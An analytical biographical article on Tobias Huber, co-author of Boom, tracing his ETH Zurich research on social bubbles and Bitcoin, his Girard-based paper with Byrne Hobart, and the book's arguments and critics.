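# Tobias Huber: the career of the co-author of Boom

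## Education and research on bubbles at ETH Zurich

Tobias Huber is a Swiss writer and investor best known for *Boom: Bubbles and the End of Stagnation*, which he wrote with the newsletter writer Byrne Hobart and which Stripe Press published in November 2024. He and Hobart are also partners at Anomaly, a technology investment firm. *Are We Under-Bubbled?*, in The New Atlantis, summarises their argument that speculative manias almost always end in collapse but still do good on balance, because a few huge successes outweigh the losses. Huber had worked on that idea for years before the book, as a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, the Swiss federal institute of technology.

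Huber had an MA in philosophy from UWE Bristol, according to the title page of his dissertation, *Accelerating Innovation* (2021). According to *Tobias A. Huber*, a profile by the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), he also has a background in economics and worked as an independent researcher and trader before the doctorate. At ETH he joined the Chair of Entrepreneurial Risks under Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial crashes. He also coordinated INET's working group on complexity economics, a school whose proponents treat the economy as many interacting agents and doubt that it ever settles into equilibrium. The profile, which dates from his time as a doctoral researcher, gives his thesis topic as bitcoin and cryptocurrency markets. The finished dissertation is about innovation in general, with Bitcoin as one of three case studies.

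Standard finance defines a bubble by comparing an asset's price with its fundamental value. For a share, that value is the cash its owner can expect from it, discounted to today. Sometimes buyers pay far more than that because they expect the price to keep rising and see others buying. The price then climbs further above the fundamental value until a crash brings it back. Sornette took a more favorable view of bubbles than this account, which treats them simply as expensive mistakes.

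### The Social Bubble Hypothesis

In *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007), Sornette extended the definition of a bubble from prices to human affairs in general. By his definition, a bubble occurs when excessive public or political expectations lead people into over-enthusiasm and seemingly unreasonable investment and effort. He thought society needs such episodes because people usually avoid the large risks that large returns require. His group later coined the term "social bubble" for this process. In *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014), the group presents the term as free of any value judgement, although the word "bubble" usually implies one.

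Huber breaks the process into four phases. First, a small group of technologists, investors or early adopters backs an idea strongly. Their exuberance then attracts attention and money, and each newcomer makes the next one feel safer. In the third phase, the inflow looks like proof that the idea is sound, so ventures multiply around it and the prices of the companies involved rise faster. Finally, interest runs out, the money stops coming, and prices may crash. The key claim is that in the middle of this process people commit themselves beyond what a standard cost-benefit analysis could justify, and so try things that nobody would otherwise have paid for. Most of these attempts fail, but the results of the successful ones can outlast the enthusiasm.

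The Apollo programme is the group's main example of a bubble. Gisler and Sornette (2008), in *Bubbles in Society*, begin in early 1961, when President Kennedy balked at the price of a Moon landing. In April the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit and the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba failed. On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress for a landing within the decade. Vice President Johnson lobbied political and business leaders one by one, and once some powerful people had endorsed the plan, the rest found it easier to follow. Apollo's budget rose from $160 million in 1962 to $2.97 billion in 1966, just under 0.4% of American GDP. At its peak the programme employed 400,000 people. Gisler and Sornette also count bodily risk as a kind of investment. John Stapp, who studied how much deceleration a human being can survive, rode a rocket sled, endured 40 g, and permanently damaged his eyesight over the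 course of his experiments. Enthusiasm for Apollo later faded. By 1972 the budget had fallen to $601 million, and the landings stopped.

The obvious rival explanation is the Cold War. Gisler and Sornette reply that the Cold War outlasted Apollo, but this is a weak answer because a country can stop racing once it has won. Their budget figures are stronger evidence, since funding peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing. But the decline could also have had other causes, such as the cost of the Vietnam War and the fact that large projects get cheaper once the hardware exists. Their definition is also hard to apply, because a Moon landing has no market price. Whether Apollo went beyond what a cost-benefit analysis would justify depends on how much one values national prestige, which Kennedy and Johnson valued highly.

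Huber fits the hypothesis into a larger scheme that he takes from the economic historian Carlota Perez. She counts five technological revolutions since the late eighteenth century:

- mechanised factories, water power and canals
- steam and railways
- steel, electricity and heavy engineering
- oil, cars and mass production
- information and communication technology

Each cycle lasts about half a century. In the "installation" period, a surge of speculative investment pays for the new infrastructure. After a crash, the technology spreads through the rest of the economy in the "deployment" period, as it did after the British railway mania of the 1840s. Huber's only objection is that a fifty-year cycle is too broad to explain why a particular project took off in a particular decade. He offers the Social Bubble Hypothesis to explain what investors, engineers and officials do within the cycle.

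### Putting a value on Bitcoin

Apollo had no fundamental value to compare with its cost. Bitcoin at least has a price, and in March 2018, three months after that price had peaked at almost $20,000, Huber was the third of five authors of *Are Bitcoin Bubbles Predictable?*, by Wheatley, Sornette and colleagues (2018). Bitcoin pays no dividends, so the authors needed another yardstick. They took Metcalfe's law, a rule from the 1980s by which the value of a network grows with the square of the number of its users, and let the data choose the exponent:

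ln(p) = α + β ln(u)

Here p is the total market value of all bitcoins and u is the number of active users, approximated by the number of active addresses. The best fit to 2,782 daily values from July 2010 to February 2018 is α = 1.51 and β = 1.69. Doubling the number of users therefore multiplies the value by 2^1.69, or about 3.2, compared with 4 under Metcalfe's exponent of 2. Huber and his co-authors interpret the lower exponent as a sign of a sparser network. Metcalfe's exponent assumes that everybody connects to everybody, while an exponent near 1.67 implies that in a network of a million people each connects to about 10,000.

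They then looked for long departures above the fitted value, and found four. An earlier one, in 2011, falls outside their price data.

| Start | Peak | Growth in market value | Event that the authors link to the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | August 2012 | 3.1-fold | Ponzi fraud at Bitcoins Savings & Trust |
| January 2013 | April 2013 | 20-fold | Breakdown of the Mt. Gox exchange under heavy trading |
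| October 2013 | November 2013 | 6.8-fold | Chinese central bank bars financial institutions from using bitcoin |
| June 2015 | December 2017 | 103-fold | South Korean threat to close exchanges |

Wheatley and colleagues give little weight to the events in the last column. In Sornette's model of bubbles, the growth rate keeps rising and would become infinite at some critical date, so the trend has to break by then. As that date approaches, swings between greed and fear come faster, and the market becomes so unstable that almost any bad news is enough to break the trend.

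The journal version, *Are Bitcoin bubbles predictable?* (Wheatley, Sornette and colleagues, 2019), adds a test on the 2017 bubble. The authors repeatedly refitted the model as data were added and got a strong alarm about two weeks before the turning point of 17 December. The test relied on hindsight, because they chose the starting dates of the fits by counting back from a peak they already knew. They also concede that there are too few large bubbles to establish how often the method would raise a false alarm. Using the number of users to estimate bitcoin's value has weaknesses too, most of which the authors point out. One person can hold many addresses, and a rising price attracts users, so the number of users partly depends on the value it is supposed to explain.

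In March 2018, they forecast many months of volatile sideways prices for bitcoin. Its market value was then $170 billion, while three variants of the user-based estimate put its fundamental value at $44, $33 and $22 billion. For the end of 2018, the same variants gave $77, $64 and $39 billion. Bitcoin traded mostly between about $6,000 and $10,000 until November, then dropped and finished the year below $4,000, which made all the coins together worth roughly $65 billion. The fall was sharper than "sideways" suggested, but the diagnosis of overvaluation held up and the year-end value was within the predicted range. It was a good forecast, although the top of that range was twice the bottom and one year cannot show that the number of users sets the price.

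### The three papers of the dissertation

Huber completed his doctorate in 2021, after feedback from Byrne Hobart among others. The dissertation asks what drives progress in science and technology. It starts from the premise that progress depends on people's choices and on circumstances that could have been different. Some writers expect technology to accelerate by itself towards a "singularity" of superhuman intelligence, and others expect growth to end inevitably in collapse. Huber rejects the assumption both groups share, that the course of history is predetermined, but leaves open whether progress has stagnated since the 1970s. His premise explains much of his interest in bubbles, because if nothing guarantees progress, it matters what gets people to take the risks it requires.

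The oldest of the papers, from 2016, is about econophysics, the application of statistical physics to markets. The hedge-fund manager George Soros had argued that the methods of physics must fail there because markets are reflexive: expectations move prices and prices then move expectations, whereas a planet's orbit doesn't depend on what astronomers expect. Huber and Sornette answer with a survey of the field that includes a conceptual argument. If markets are efficient, the price p is the best available forecast of a share's true value p*, so p* = p + ε, where ε is an unpredictable error. Adding an independent error increases variation, so the true value should vary more than the price. In fact prices vary much more than true values, which economists call the excess volatility puzzle. Huber and Sornette remove the puzzle by reversing the equation to p = p* + ε, which makes the price an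 imperfect copy of the true value.

That step alone does not show where the noise comes from, and the argument depends more on measurements. Vladimir Filimonov and Sornette had borrowed a statistical model of earthquake aftershocks, in which each event can set off others, to estimate how much trading is a reaction to earlier trading. In futures on the S&P 500 share index, the proportion rose from 30% to between 70% and 80% between 1998 and 2010. Other work from Sornette's group found that crashes that build up inside the market are about twice as common as crashes that follow an outside shock. Huber and Sornette conclude that reflexivity is measurable and that a physics of markets is possible, though it will need to draw on biology and the behavioural sciences. They rely heavily on one laboratory's results. The part useful for Huber's later work is the idea that a market can produce a bubble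 without any news.

In *Boom, Bust, and Bitcoin* (2020), Huber and Sornette returned to the price spikes of the 2018 study and asked what benefits they had brought. The evidence this time is mostly historical, and includes the design of the software, the posts of Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor Satoshi Nakamoto, and the disputes among his followers. Miners secure the network by solving puzzles that take a lot of computing power, and earn new bitcoins in return. A higher price therefore pays for more computing power, which makes the network harder to attack. The added security attracts investors and start-ups, who push the price up again. Nakamoto described a loop of this kind in February 2009.

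When a bitcoin was still worth nothing, only conviction could keep people working on it, and Huber and Sornette take Bitcoin's religious overtones seriously. They point to its vanished founder, the founding text that rival camps interpret, and the 2017 schism that produced Bitcoin Cash. The believers, mostly cryptographers and programmers, passed their enthusiasm to a circle of technology investors. Small speculators followed and fed the 2013 bubble, and a broader public and some institutions had arrived by 2017. Huber and Sornette conclude that the bubbles bootstrapped Bitcoin into existence, because each one brought in new people and left behind exchanges and other services.

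This is compatible with the 2018 paper, since an asset can trade at four times its worth and the excess can pay for its own infrastructure. The authors also admit that the loop can run backwards, as it did in 2018. The paper does not establish that anyone else benefits much. A good part of what Bitcoin's bubbles built, such as exchanges and futures markets, serves speculation in Bitcoin, whereas railways still carried coal after the railway mania ended.

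Clean technology makes a better test for that reason. With Sornette and a third author, Huber studied the boom of 2004 to 2008 in solar power, biofuels, batteries and related fields, and asked whether it had accelerated innovation. They found that the boom was held together by a story of crisis, catastrophe and salvation rather than by any single technology. The story drew in venture capital and government money, which paid for trial and error on many technologies and materials at once. Despite spectacular losses, they conclude, the bubble took much of the risk out of a new class of technologies and set off a massive fall in costs, so that wide adoption came a decade after the crash. Events did happen in that order, but the cause is harder to establish, because European subsidies and Chinese factories also pushed costs down, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the venture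 capital.

### The essays of 2017 and 2019

Huber presented the same ideas to a wider public on the blogging platform Medium. In *Bubbles* (2017), he begins with the worry that Silicon Valley was in a bubble, with Uber valued at more than $60 billion, and argues that this might not be bad. A radically new technology needs money before anyone can calculate the return. The state often invests first, as the US Defense Department's research agency did with the internet, and speculators follow. Much of their money is wasted, but Huber regards the waste as a necessary part of the search. He owes this point to the venture capitalist and economist William Janeway, who described economic growth in a later lecture, *The Necessity of Bubbles* (2022), as a matter of "trial and error and error and error".

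Huber also defends dotcom investors as rational. He suggests that buying a dotcom share was like buying an option on a market that might never exist, and options become more valuable as uncertainty increases. This argument goes slightly too far, because if the option was worth what people paid for it, there was no bubble by the standard definition.

Huber separates productive bubbles from destructive ones with two questions borrowed from Janeway, which ask what people are speculating on and in which part of the financial system. The second question matters more. The dotcom crash destroyed almost $6 trillion, but the damage stayed largely within the capital markets and the foundations of the internet survived. The damage from the credit bubble of 2004 to 2007 spread through the whole economy. Huber also judges bubbles by whether they raise productivity. Productive bubbles do, while most bubbles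 since the 1980s fed consumption through debt.

An observer can check where speculation is happening while a bubble is still growing, but the bubble's productivity shows up only years later. Huber's treatment of clean technology shows how much this delay matters. In 2017 he wrote that the clean-tech bubble had been less productive than the dotcom bubble. His 2021 dissertation presented the clean-tech bubble as an example of one that accelerates innovation.

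At the end of the 2017 essay, Huber names artificial intelligence and clean energy as fields that could produce the next productive bubbles, because each has a compelling story about the future. He also says that such a bubble is needed. The essay appeared more than five years before the release of ChatGPT.

*Bubbles As Innovation Accelerators*, published on Medium on 3 March 2019, again argues that bubbles boost innovation. The writer David Perell recommended it in 2020, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel did so in 2022. Near the beginning, Huber repeats the figure of almost $6 trillion lost after the dotcom collapse. The excerpt from *Boom* that Big Think published contains nearly the same sentence, next to a definition of a bubble that follows the dissertation almost word for word.

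## How the work with Byrne Hobart began

Byrne Hobart worked as an analyst at the hedge fund SAC Capital from 2012 to 2014. He began publishing essays in earnest in 2018, first on Medium and later in The Diff, his newsletter on finance and technology. He has no university degree, and he was little known when he met Huber. According to Mercury's *Byrne Hobart, the unlikely oracle* (2023), the newsletter had about 1,200 readers at the start of 2020 and more than 50,000 a few years later. In February 2023 he wrote that Silicon Valley Bank was technically insolvent at market prices. Depositors fled two weeks later, and one technology writer suggested that the newsletter had set off the run. Fortune covered the theory in *Silicon Valley Bank may be victim of first social media bank run* (2023).

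Hobart and Huber agree that Huber wrote first. In a post on The Diff announcing their first paper, Hobart recalled reading an essay on bubbles as innovation accelerators. A friend then sent him the same essay and suggested that he contact the author. Before he did, Huber contacted him and proposed a collaboration. Huber gave his version after *Boom* came out, in *Masters of Boom*, a joint interview for Blaze Media's magazine Frontier. He said he had emailed Hobart after finding a post in which Hobart compared financial bubbles to Gnostic heresies, religious teachings that promised salvation through secret knowledge. Hobart replied that he had already drafted a message to Huber.

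The accounts are consistent, since Hobart could have drafted a message without sending it. Huber published the essay on 3 March 2019, and the paper is dated 11 October. Hobart wrote that they had spent "the last few months" on the paper, so the first email probably dates from the spring or summer of that year.

### Mimetic theory

The paper applies the ideas of René Girard (1923–2015), a French literary theorist who taught at Stanford, to financial bubbles. Girard thought that people copy their desires from one another, apart from instincts such as hunger. "Man is the creature who does not know what to desire," he wrote, as quoted in WIRED's *Bad Algorithms Didn’t Break Democracy* (2020). Someone who buys the same car as an admired colleague is trying to want what the colleague wants, not only to act like him, and values the car mostly because of him.

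As Ribbonfarm's *Fluid Rigor* (2017) explains, a person who copies a model's desires becomes the model's rival, because both now want the same thing. If they can't share it, each one's resistance convinces the other that it is worth having. Hobart goes further, arguing that people want something *because* of the competition, and that success is a story they tell themselves about wanting their rivals to fail. His example is the quarrel behind the Trojan War, in which three goddesses fight over a golden apple that none of them needs.

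Rivalry also spreads by imitation. Other people copy the rivals' hostility along with their desire and join the quarrel, until the original object hardly matters and the whole community is in crisis. Girard thought that such a crisis ends when everyone turns on one person. *Rene Girard and Internet Influencers* (Hannah Arendt Center, 2024) stresses that the crowd has to believe this scapegoat is guilty, because otherwise the violence would not seem justified. Uniting against the victim restores peace, which seems to confirm the guilt. Girard believed that religious sacrifice grew out of this mechanism and that legal punishment is its modern form.

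Huber calls Girard an extremely important influence and says he discovered the investor Peter Thiel through him. At ETH, Huber worked among people who modelled crashes as the result of imitation between traders. Such models show what happens when traders copy one another strongly enough, but they need not explain why traders do so. Girard offered an explanation. In his account, as in these models, the crisis builds up inside the group and needs no outside shock.

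Hobart took longer to persuade. About ten years earlier he had read Girard's *Violence and the Sacred* and dismissed its author as another clever academic with an expansive but impractical theory. He changed his mind partly from watching small children, who want whichever toy another child is playing with. He had also noticed that many people he took seriously admired Girard, among them Thiel, the economist Tyler Cowen and the writers Dan Wang and Alex Danco. Danco's *Secrets about People* (2019) describes an underground cult following for Girard in Silicon Valley. Such admiration is weak evidence that Girard was right, but wanting to read an author because others value him is a good example of mimetic desire.

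After rereading Girard, Hobart decided that Girard made a good case, but he still had one serious reservation. Girard counts literary texts that support his theory in his favour, calls neutral ones irrelevant, and treats those that contradict him as misdirection.

### The argument of *Manias and Mimesis*

*Manias and Mimesis* (Hobart and Huber, 2019), a 34-page working paper on the repository SSRN, starts from the gap that Huber had come across at ETH. Hobart and Huber write that newer quantitative models had clarified the origins of bubbles and crashes by including herding, but that the underlying cause of the imitation "remains elusive".

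This overstates the gap. Economists already had several explanations for herding. An investor may infer from other people's purchases that they know something. A fund manager who loses money along with everyone else is more likely to keep his job than one who loses it alone. Girard's ideas had also been applied to markets before. Orléan (1989), in *Mimetic contagion and speculative bubbles*, treated market conventions as the outcome of a mimetic process and hoped this would explain why opinions in a market become less diverse during a bubble. Hobart and Huber's version is distinctive in its claim about motive. Subversion with 1517's *029. 1517 at Home*, a recording of a workshop that Hobart gave on the theory, summarises it as the view that bubbles come from copying desire, not behaviour.

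The paper's cases run from the British railway mania of the 1840s to the initial coin offerings (ICOs) of the 2010s, in which start-ups sold new digital tokens to the public, often before they had a product. Hobart asks whether an ICO was an attempt to cash in on Bitcoin's creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, or an attempt to *be* him. He also says the paper explains why every ICO had too many founders. If people wanted Nakamoto's position more than his coins, many would want to be founders. But founders usually kept some of the tokens, so greed would have the same effect.

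Another case is what Hobart calls the takeover of the postwar corporate establishment by MBAs, with help from sloppy accounting. He almost certainly means the conglomerate boom of the 1960s, in which companies raised their earnings per share by buying other companies. Suppose a company earns $10 million a year and has 10 million shares, which trade at 20 times earnings, or $20 each. It buys a duller company that also earns $10 million but is worth only 10 times earnings, and pays the $100 million price with 5 million new shares. The combined company earns $20 million on 15 million shares, so earnings per share rise from $1 to $1.33 although neither business has improved. If investors mistake this for growth and still pay 20 times earnings, the share price rises to almost $27, which makes the next purchase easier and gives other managers a result they can see and copy.

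Much of the rest is about what manias leave behind. Hobart and Huber use the political scientist James C. Scott's term "legibility" for the ability to see the world in measurable detail, and argue that bubbles increase it. Global trade led to the measurement of longitude, and railways made people time their journeys to the minute. Steam engines drove factory machines through shafts and belts, which favoured compact buildings of several storeys, but electric motors let owners spread the machines out on one floor. Hobart says the biggest internet companies each turned some part of the world into a database with a web page in front, but this was obvious only afterwards.

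The paper also applies the theory to the present. Hobart mentions the "metaphysical unsoundness" of passive investing. The worry is that a typical index fund buys shares in proportion to their market value, so its holdings reflect what other investors already want.

Hobart and Huber conclude that bubbles are good for society, mainly because they suddenly and greatly improve supply chains and give sociopaths a satisfying pursuit that does less damage than the alternatives. Keynes made a point similar to the second in 1936, when he wrote that it is better for a man to tyrannise over his bank balance than over his fellow citizens. The argument about sociopaths holds for a founder who might otherwise have become a warlord, but less so for one who would otherwise have run an ordinary business honestly.

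Hobart observed that people remember bubbles in reverse. A transformative innovation usually begins with a few people who have strange ideas and a high tolerance for risk. The boom around it then becomes larger and more impersonal, and it ends in a shortage of cash. But the public talks about abstractions such as "technology" or "housing" during the boom, then looks for someone to blame after the crash.

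### The railway mania, step by step

The railway mania is a good case for testing Girard's sequence. The Liverpool and Manchester line, which opened in 1830, carried far more passengers than the coaches on the same route had, and paid its investors large dividends. Its success gave other investors a model to copy. A first speculative boom in the mid-1830s collapsed, but some of its projects succeeded a few years later, and people came to think that the boom had ended too early. In the early 1840s the Bank of England cut interest rates. According to FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania*, buyers also had to put down only 10% of a share's price, which let many more people join in.

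Rivalry then led even profitable, well-run companies to build branches and buy other lines, and their profits plummeted. In Girard's terms, each wanted a piece of territory because a competitor might take it. The crisis came when the companies demanded the unpaid part of the share price and many investors did not have the money.

The scapegoat was George Hudson, a former draper who had come to control a large part of the network. He had committed real abuses and lost his position in 1849. But fraud caused a much smaller share of the mania's losses than people later remembered, and blaming Hudson let investors avoid thinking about their own mistakes.

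Most of this story makes sense without Girard. Large dividends were a sensible reason to buy railway shares, and a company that lets a competitor into its territory loses traffic. Cheap credit and small deposits also explain the timing, which mimetic theory does not, since people had envied railway shareholders for more than a decade. Girard is more useful on Hudson, because standard herding models end with the crash and don't predict whom people will blame for it.

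### Does Girard add anything to herding?

*Bubbles and Volatility of Stock Prices*, a discussion paper from the Financial Markets Group at the London School of Economics, models bubbles without Girard's psychology of envy and scapegoating. The traders in the model know that their information is incomplete, so they adjust their prices based partly on their own estimates of value and partly on imitation. This "mimetic contagion" is enough to produce the birth, life and bursting of a bubble.

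An article in Mises Daily rejects the idea of contagion, arguing that if imitation drove prices, every purchase would start a frenzy, so the theory cannot predict which speculations will become bubbles. Quantitative models can answer this objection. If a proportion *n* of all trades are reactions to earlier trades, each trade that starts for some outside reason leads to 1/(1 − *n*) trades in total. At *n* = 0.3, roughly the figure Sornette's group found for S&P 500 futures in 1998, that makes 1.4 trades. At 0.8, the top of their range for 2010, it makes 5, and as *n* approaches 1 the total grows without limit. So most purchases lead to few further trades, and a frenzy needs unusually strong imitation. The objection is stronger against Girard's version, which has no quantity like *n* that anyone could measure in advance.

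Still, Girard's theory makes some predictions of its own. Investors who copy others because they think the others know something should stop when they learn that the others are guessing. Investors who copy desires should carry on, and should care more about a neighbour's profits than a distant expert's. An experiment could test this, but historical case studies mostly can't, because they show who bought but seldom why. Even a positive result would not show that Girard's theory is the right one, since economists can predict much the same behaviour by assuming that people care about being richer or poorer than their neighbours.

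The scapegoat is a better test of Girard's theory, which implies that the blame should fall on one person, go well beyond what that person did, and calm everyone else down. Hudson fits the first two parts. But people look for culprits after almost any disaster, including ones that did not begin with rivalry, and it is hard to name a single person whom investors blamed for the end of the ICO boom. A proper test would compare many crashes, including some without an obvious villain, and check whether punishing someone restored calm. The cases in Hobart and Huber's abstract are all manias or market distortions, so they offer no comparison with episodes in which people imitated one another and no bubble followed. Hobart's reservation about Girard's way of reading novels applies here too, because if a theory can explain every outcome, the outcomes that fit it are weak evidence for it.

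The theory is therefore more useful for interpreting a bubble than for predicting one. It may explain why people stay in a boom after it no longer makes financial sense, and why they remember the crash as a crime.

### Readers of the paper and the dissertation

One copy of the SSRN record for *Manias and Mimesis* shows 4,620 downloads and at most two citations. The writer David Perell called the paper "outstanding" in February 2020, and the financial commentator Kyla Scanlon recommended it two years later, according to the reading-list site upcarta. Luke Burgis cited it in *Wanting*, his book on mimetic desire. Burgis (2024) recounts in *Mimesis, Technology, and the Apocalypse* that he also invited both authors to a conference in Washington in November 2023, where they presented a new essay on Girard and technology.

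Huber was still a doctoral student when he and Hobart wrote the paper, but it is not one of the three in his dissertation, and SSRN lists him as independent. The thesis abstract relies on the Social Bubble Hypothesis and mentions neither Girard nor mimesis, although Arena Magazine's *Bubbling Up* describes the thesis as a study of "mimetic speculation". In the acknowledgements, Huber thanks Hobart for "valuable feedback and input" but does not say on which parts of the thesis.

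## Writing Boom and publishing it with Stripe Press

After *Manias and Mimesis* appeared in 2019, Huber proposed that he and Hobart write a book on the causes of stagnation. He had learned that Peter Thiel, the chess champion Garry Kasparov and the PayPal co-founder Max Levchin had planned such a book but abandoned it. In the joint interview with Blaze Media, the main source for how *Boom* came about, Huber recalls telling Hobart that this was "the most important non-existent book in existence". Hobart agreed, a decision he says they regretted a few times. They soon decided to approach the subject through bubbles, and Hobart credits Huber's earlier work with showing them that bubbles could help explain cultural as well as economic stagnation.

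Their publisher, Stripe Press, is the book imprint of Stripe, a payments company founded by the brothers Patrick and John Collison. The imprint's tagline is "Ideas for Progress". Hobart contacted John Collison once he and Huber had drafted a first outline. Around the same time, Tyler Cowen, who had given them early feedback, mentioned the book to Patrick Collison. Huber says that Stripe Press chose them, despite Hobart's approach.

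Stripe Press published Hobart and Huber's *Boom* on 19 November 2024 as a 304-page hardback. According to the interview show Keen On America, Cowen, Thiel and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen all endorsed it. Neither Cowen nor Thiel was a neutral judge, since Cowen had already supported the book and Thiel's abandoned project had inspired it.

### The stagnation thesis

Thiel complained more than a decade ago that people had expected flying cars and got 140 characters, then the maximum length of a tweet. According to Reason's *Byrne Hobart* (2024), he meant that software had advanced quickly while progress in the physical world stayed slow.

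Economists look for the slowdown in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital cannot explain. A common version of the calculation is

output growth = productivity growth + ⅓ × capital growth + ⅔ × labour growth

where the fractions are roughly the shares of national income that go to capital and labour. If capital grows by 3% a year, hours worked by 1.5% and output by 4%, the inputs account for two points of growth and productivity for the other two. In an interview with City Journal (2024), Hobart put productivity growth in the mid-twentieth century at about 2% a year and said that it had roughly halved since about 1970. At 2%, the same workers and machines produce twice as much after 35 years. At 1%, that takes 70 years. Hobart also warned that the figure is noisy. It often rises in the first year of a recession, for instance, because companies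 fire their least productive workers first.

Cowen's explanation is that rich countries have already picked the "low-hanging fruit", the discoveries that were easy to make and brought large gains. Hobart considers a version of this the most defensible starting point, but he thinks regulation and education also played a part. A country gains once from finding the clever children of farmers and sending them to Princeton, and it gains nothing further when their own children go there.

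In *Boom*, Hobart and Huber call the low-hanging-fruit argument plausible but incomplete, because they see the same exhaustion in science and culture, including the endless remakes of *Star Wars*. They blame a growing aversion to risk. Hobart connects it with ageing, since voters who have already done reasonably well prefer policies that protect what they have. According to The New Atlantis, Hobart and Huber also blame inflation, arguing that people invest less in the future when money keeps losing value.

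In his 2021 dissertation, Huber described work by Peter Cauwels and Didier Sornette, who counted the discoverers and inventors active each year and found a decline since the early 1970s, both in total and per head. He left the question of stagnation open, whereas *Boom* takes stagnation as its starting point.

Cowen has come to think the stagnation is ending, but Hobart and Huber disagree. Arena Magazine's reviewer objected on launch day that a world in which an OpenAI model can solve doctoral-level maths problems does not feel stagnant. AI has advanced a long way since then, which strengthens the objection, although a new technology can take years to show up in productivity figures.

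### Nine chapters and two authors

In *Boom*, Hobart and Huber move from a diagnosis through six case studies to a philosophical conclusion:

| Part | Chapters |
|---|---|
| I. Stagnation | 1. The Ideology of Stasis; 2. From Bust to Boom: Bubbles as Innovation Accelerators |
| II. Acceleration | 3. The Manhattan Project; 4. The Apollo Program; 5. Moore's Law; 6. The Golden Age of Corporate R&D; 7. Fracking; 8. Bitcoin |
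| III. Escape | 9. Unleashing Prometheus? Technology as Salvation |

Huber and Hobart each took the lead on different chapters. Huber concentrated on the overall structure and the philosophical and theological ideas, and Hobart supported these with historical material. Huber is therefore more likely to have led the last chapter, which draws on Girard and Martin Heidegger, but neither author has said who led which chapters. Hobart says they revised the text so constantly that it was no longer clear who had written what, and that they needed outside editors to cut it down.

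The case studies rely heavily on the idea that a bubble gets people to do many things at once that they would otherwise do one after another, or never. Hobart gives the example of the Manhattan Project, where nobody knew which bomb design or method of producing the fissile material would work, so the United States tried several in parallel. With Apollo, a spacesuit or a lunar lander had no use unless somebody also built everything else. Engineers had played with such designs for years, and once Kennedy set a deadline, they all knew that the others were starting too.

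Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular pace, works similarly in their account. Software companies wrote programs too demanding for existing computers, and chip makers designed chips more powerful than existing programs needed. Suppose that preparing for the next generation costs each side 2, and earns each side 5 if both do it but nothing if only one does. Each side gains 3 if both invest but loses 2 if it invests alone, so it should invest only if it expects the other to. This is a coordination problem, in which confidence that the other side will invest can be enough to make both do so. Hobart has described such cases as an escape from a prisoner's dilemma, but a coordination problem suits his argument better. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so optimism would not help.

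### Inflection and mean-reversion bubbles

Bubbles can also wreck an economy, so Hobart and Huber need a way to tell useful bubbles from harmful ones. In a mean-reversion bubble, investors expect the future to look like the past, perhaps slightly better, and borrow heavily to profit from small differences. The American housing bubble that burst in 2008 is the standard example. Someone who buys a $300,000 house with $30,000 of savings loses all of it if prices fall by 10%. If the owner then has to sell, that pushes prices down further and puts the next owner in the same position, and the losses spread to the banks.

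In an inflection bubble, investors expect the future to be radically different. The dotcom boom is the main example, and Ben Thompson quotes *Boom*'s account of it in *The Benefits of Bubbles*, a November 2025 Stratechery essay. Huber and Hobart write that Amazon "was not a better Barnes & Noble" but a shop with unlimited shelf space. People mostly finance such bubbles by buying shares. Shareholders can lose everything, but without loans to repay, they aren't forced into sales that trigger more forced sales. Each investment also makes others more sensible. Internet providers and search engines made online shops a better idea, the shops helped to create a market for advertising, and advertising paid for free content that gave people another reason to go online.

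This distinction has two parts, what investors expect and how they pay, and correct expectations evidently don't protect an economy if people borrow enough to invest in them. Thompson points out that debt was a serious problem in the telecoms side of the dotcom boom, where many companies went bankrupt after laying far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed. Hobart gave an even harder case in his City Journal interview. Investors in the 1920s were right that electricity would change manufacturing, but electric utilities funded some of their growth with massive borrowing, and the decade ended in the crash of 1929.

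Legal Theory Blog's *Bernstein, Kovvali & Zhang on Constructive Bubbles* (2026) presents a forthcoming law article that makes a similar distinction, separating bubbles driven by leverage and financial engineering from bubbles in the real economy. Bernstein, Kovvali and Zhang say that some bubbles have paid for innovation and infrastructure that rational markets would undersupply. Their categories are defined by finance, so applying them doesn't require judging how different a future investors had in mind.

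### What came from Huber's earlier work

The title of chapter 2 comes from Huber's 2019 essay "Bubbles As Innovation Accelerators". The phrase also appears in the subtitle of Huber and Sornette's *Boom, Bust, and Bitcoin* (2020), which they published in the *Journal of Economic Issues* in 2022.

Some of the wording is also the same. In his dissertation, Huber wrote that his method "seeks to reverse-engineer how transformative progress arises" from a series of case studies. The publisher's description of *Boom* says that the authors "reverse-engineer how transformative progress arises" from the dynamics of financial bubbles. Huber probably supplied the phrase, since such specific wording is unlikely to turn up twice by chance. A sentence in the book beginning "By generating positive feedback cycles of excessive enthusiasm and investment" also appears almost unchanged in the dissertation, and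 Huber had used a rougher version in 2017.

The 2020 paper and the book's Bitcoin chapter both treat Bitcoin as a bubble that sped up its own adoption, and both compare its followers to a religious movement. In the book, the authors argue that Satoshi Nakamoto's disappearance strengthened Bitcoin because a founder who leaves early turns his first statements into a canon. The chapter probably grew out of the paper, and the Apollo chapter probably grew out of earlier research by Sornette's group, which had studied Apollo as a social bubble long before. Neither author has described how either chapter developed from this work.

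Both authors probably contributed to the distinction between inflection and mean-reversion bubbles. In 2017 Huber separated productive from destructive bubbles by whether the speculation took place in credit markets, and said that productive ones need a compelling story about the future. The newer terms combine these ideas, but it is unclear who coined them.

The emphasis on parallel work is just as hard to attribute to Hobart or Huber alone. Hobart titled a Covid-era issue of his newsletter, The Diff, *How Bubbles and Megaprojects Parallelize Innovation*, and Huber wrote in his dissertation that the clean-tech bubble "parallelized" trial and error. By then they were already working together.

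### What counts as a bubble

The most damaging criticism is that *Boom* applies the word "bubble" to things that don't meet the standard definition. That definition, which the St. Louis Fed's *What Is an Economic Bubble?* (2026) also uses, requires a market price, and the Manhattan Project had none. Hobart and Huber also include "filter bubbles", groups that shut out the rest of the world because they believe they know something others don't. Their examples are the conspiracy theory QAnon and the vaccine maker Moderna, which ignored the consensus that an mRNA vaccine was impractical in the short term.

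In a December 2024 book review, the blogger behind Bayesian Investor found the claim that bubbles are good "somewhat true", partly because *Boom* redefines "bubble" in ways that help make the claim true. The New Atlantis also complained that the book's several definitions leave readers unsure what counts as a bubble.

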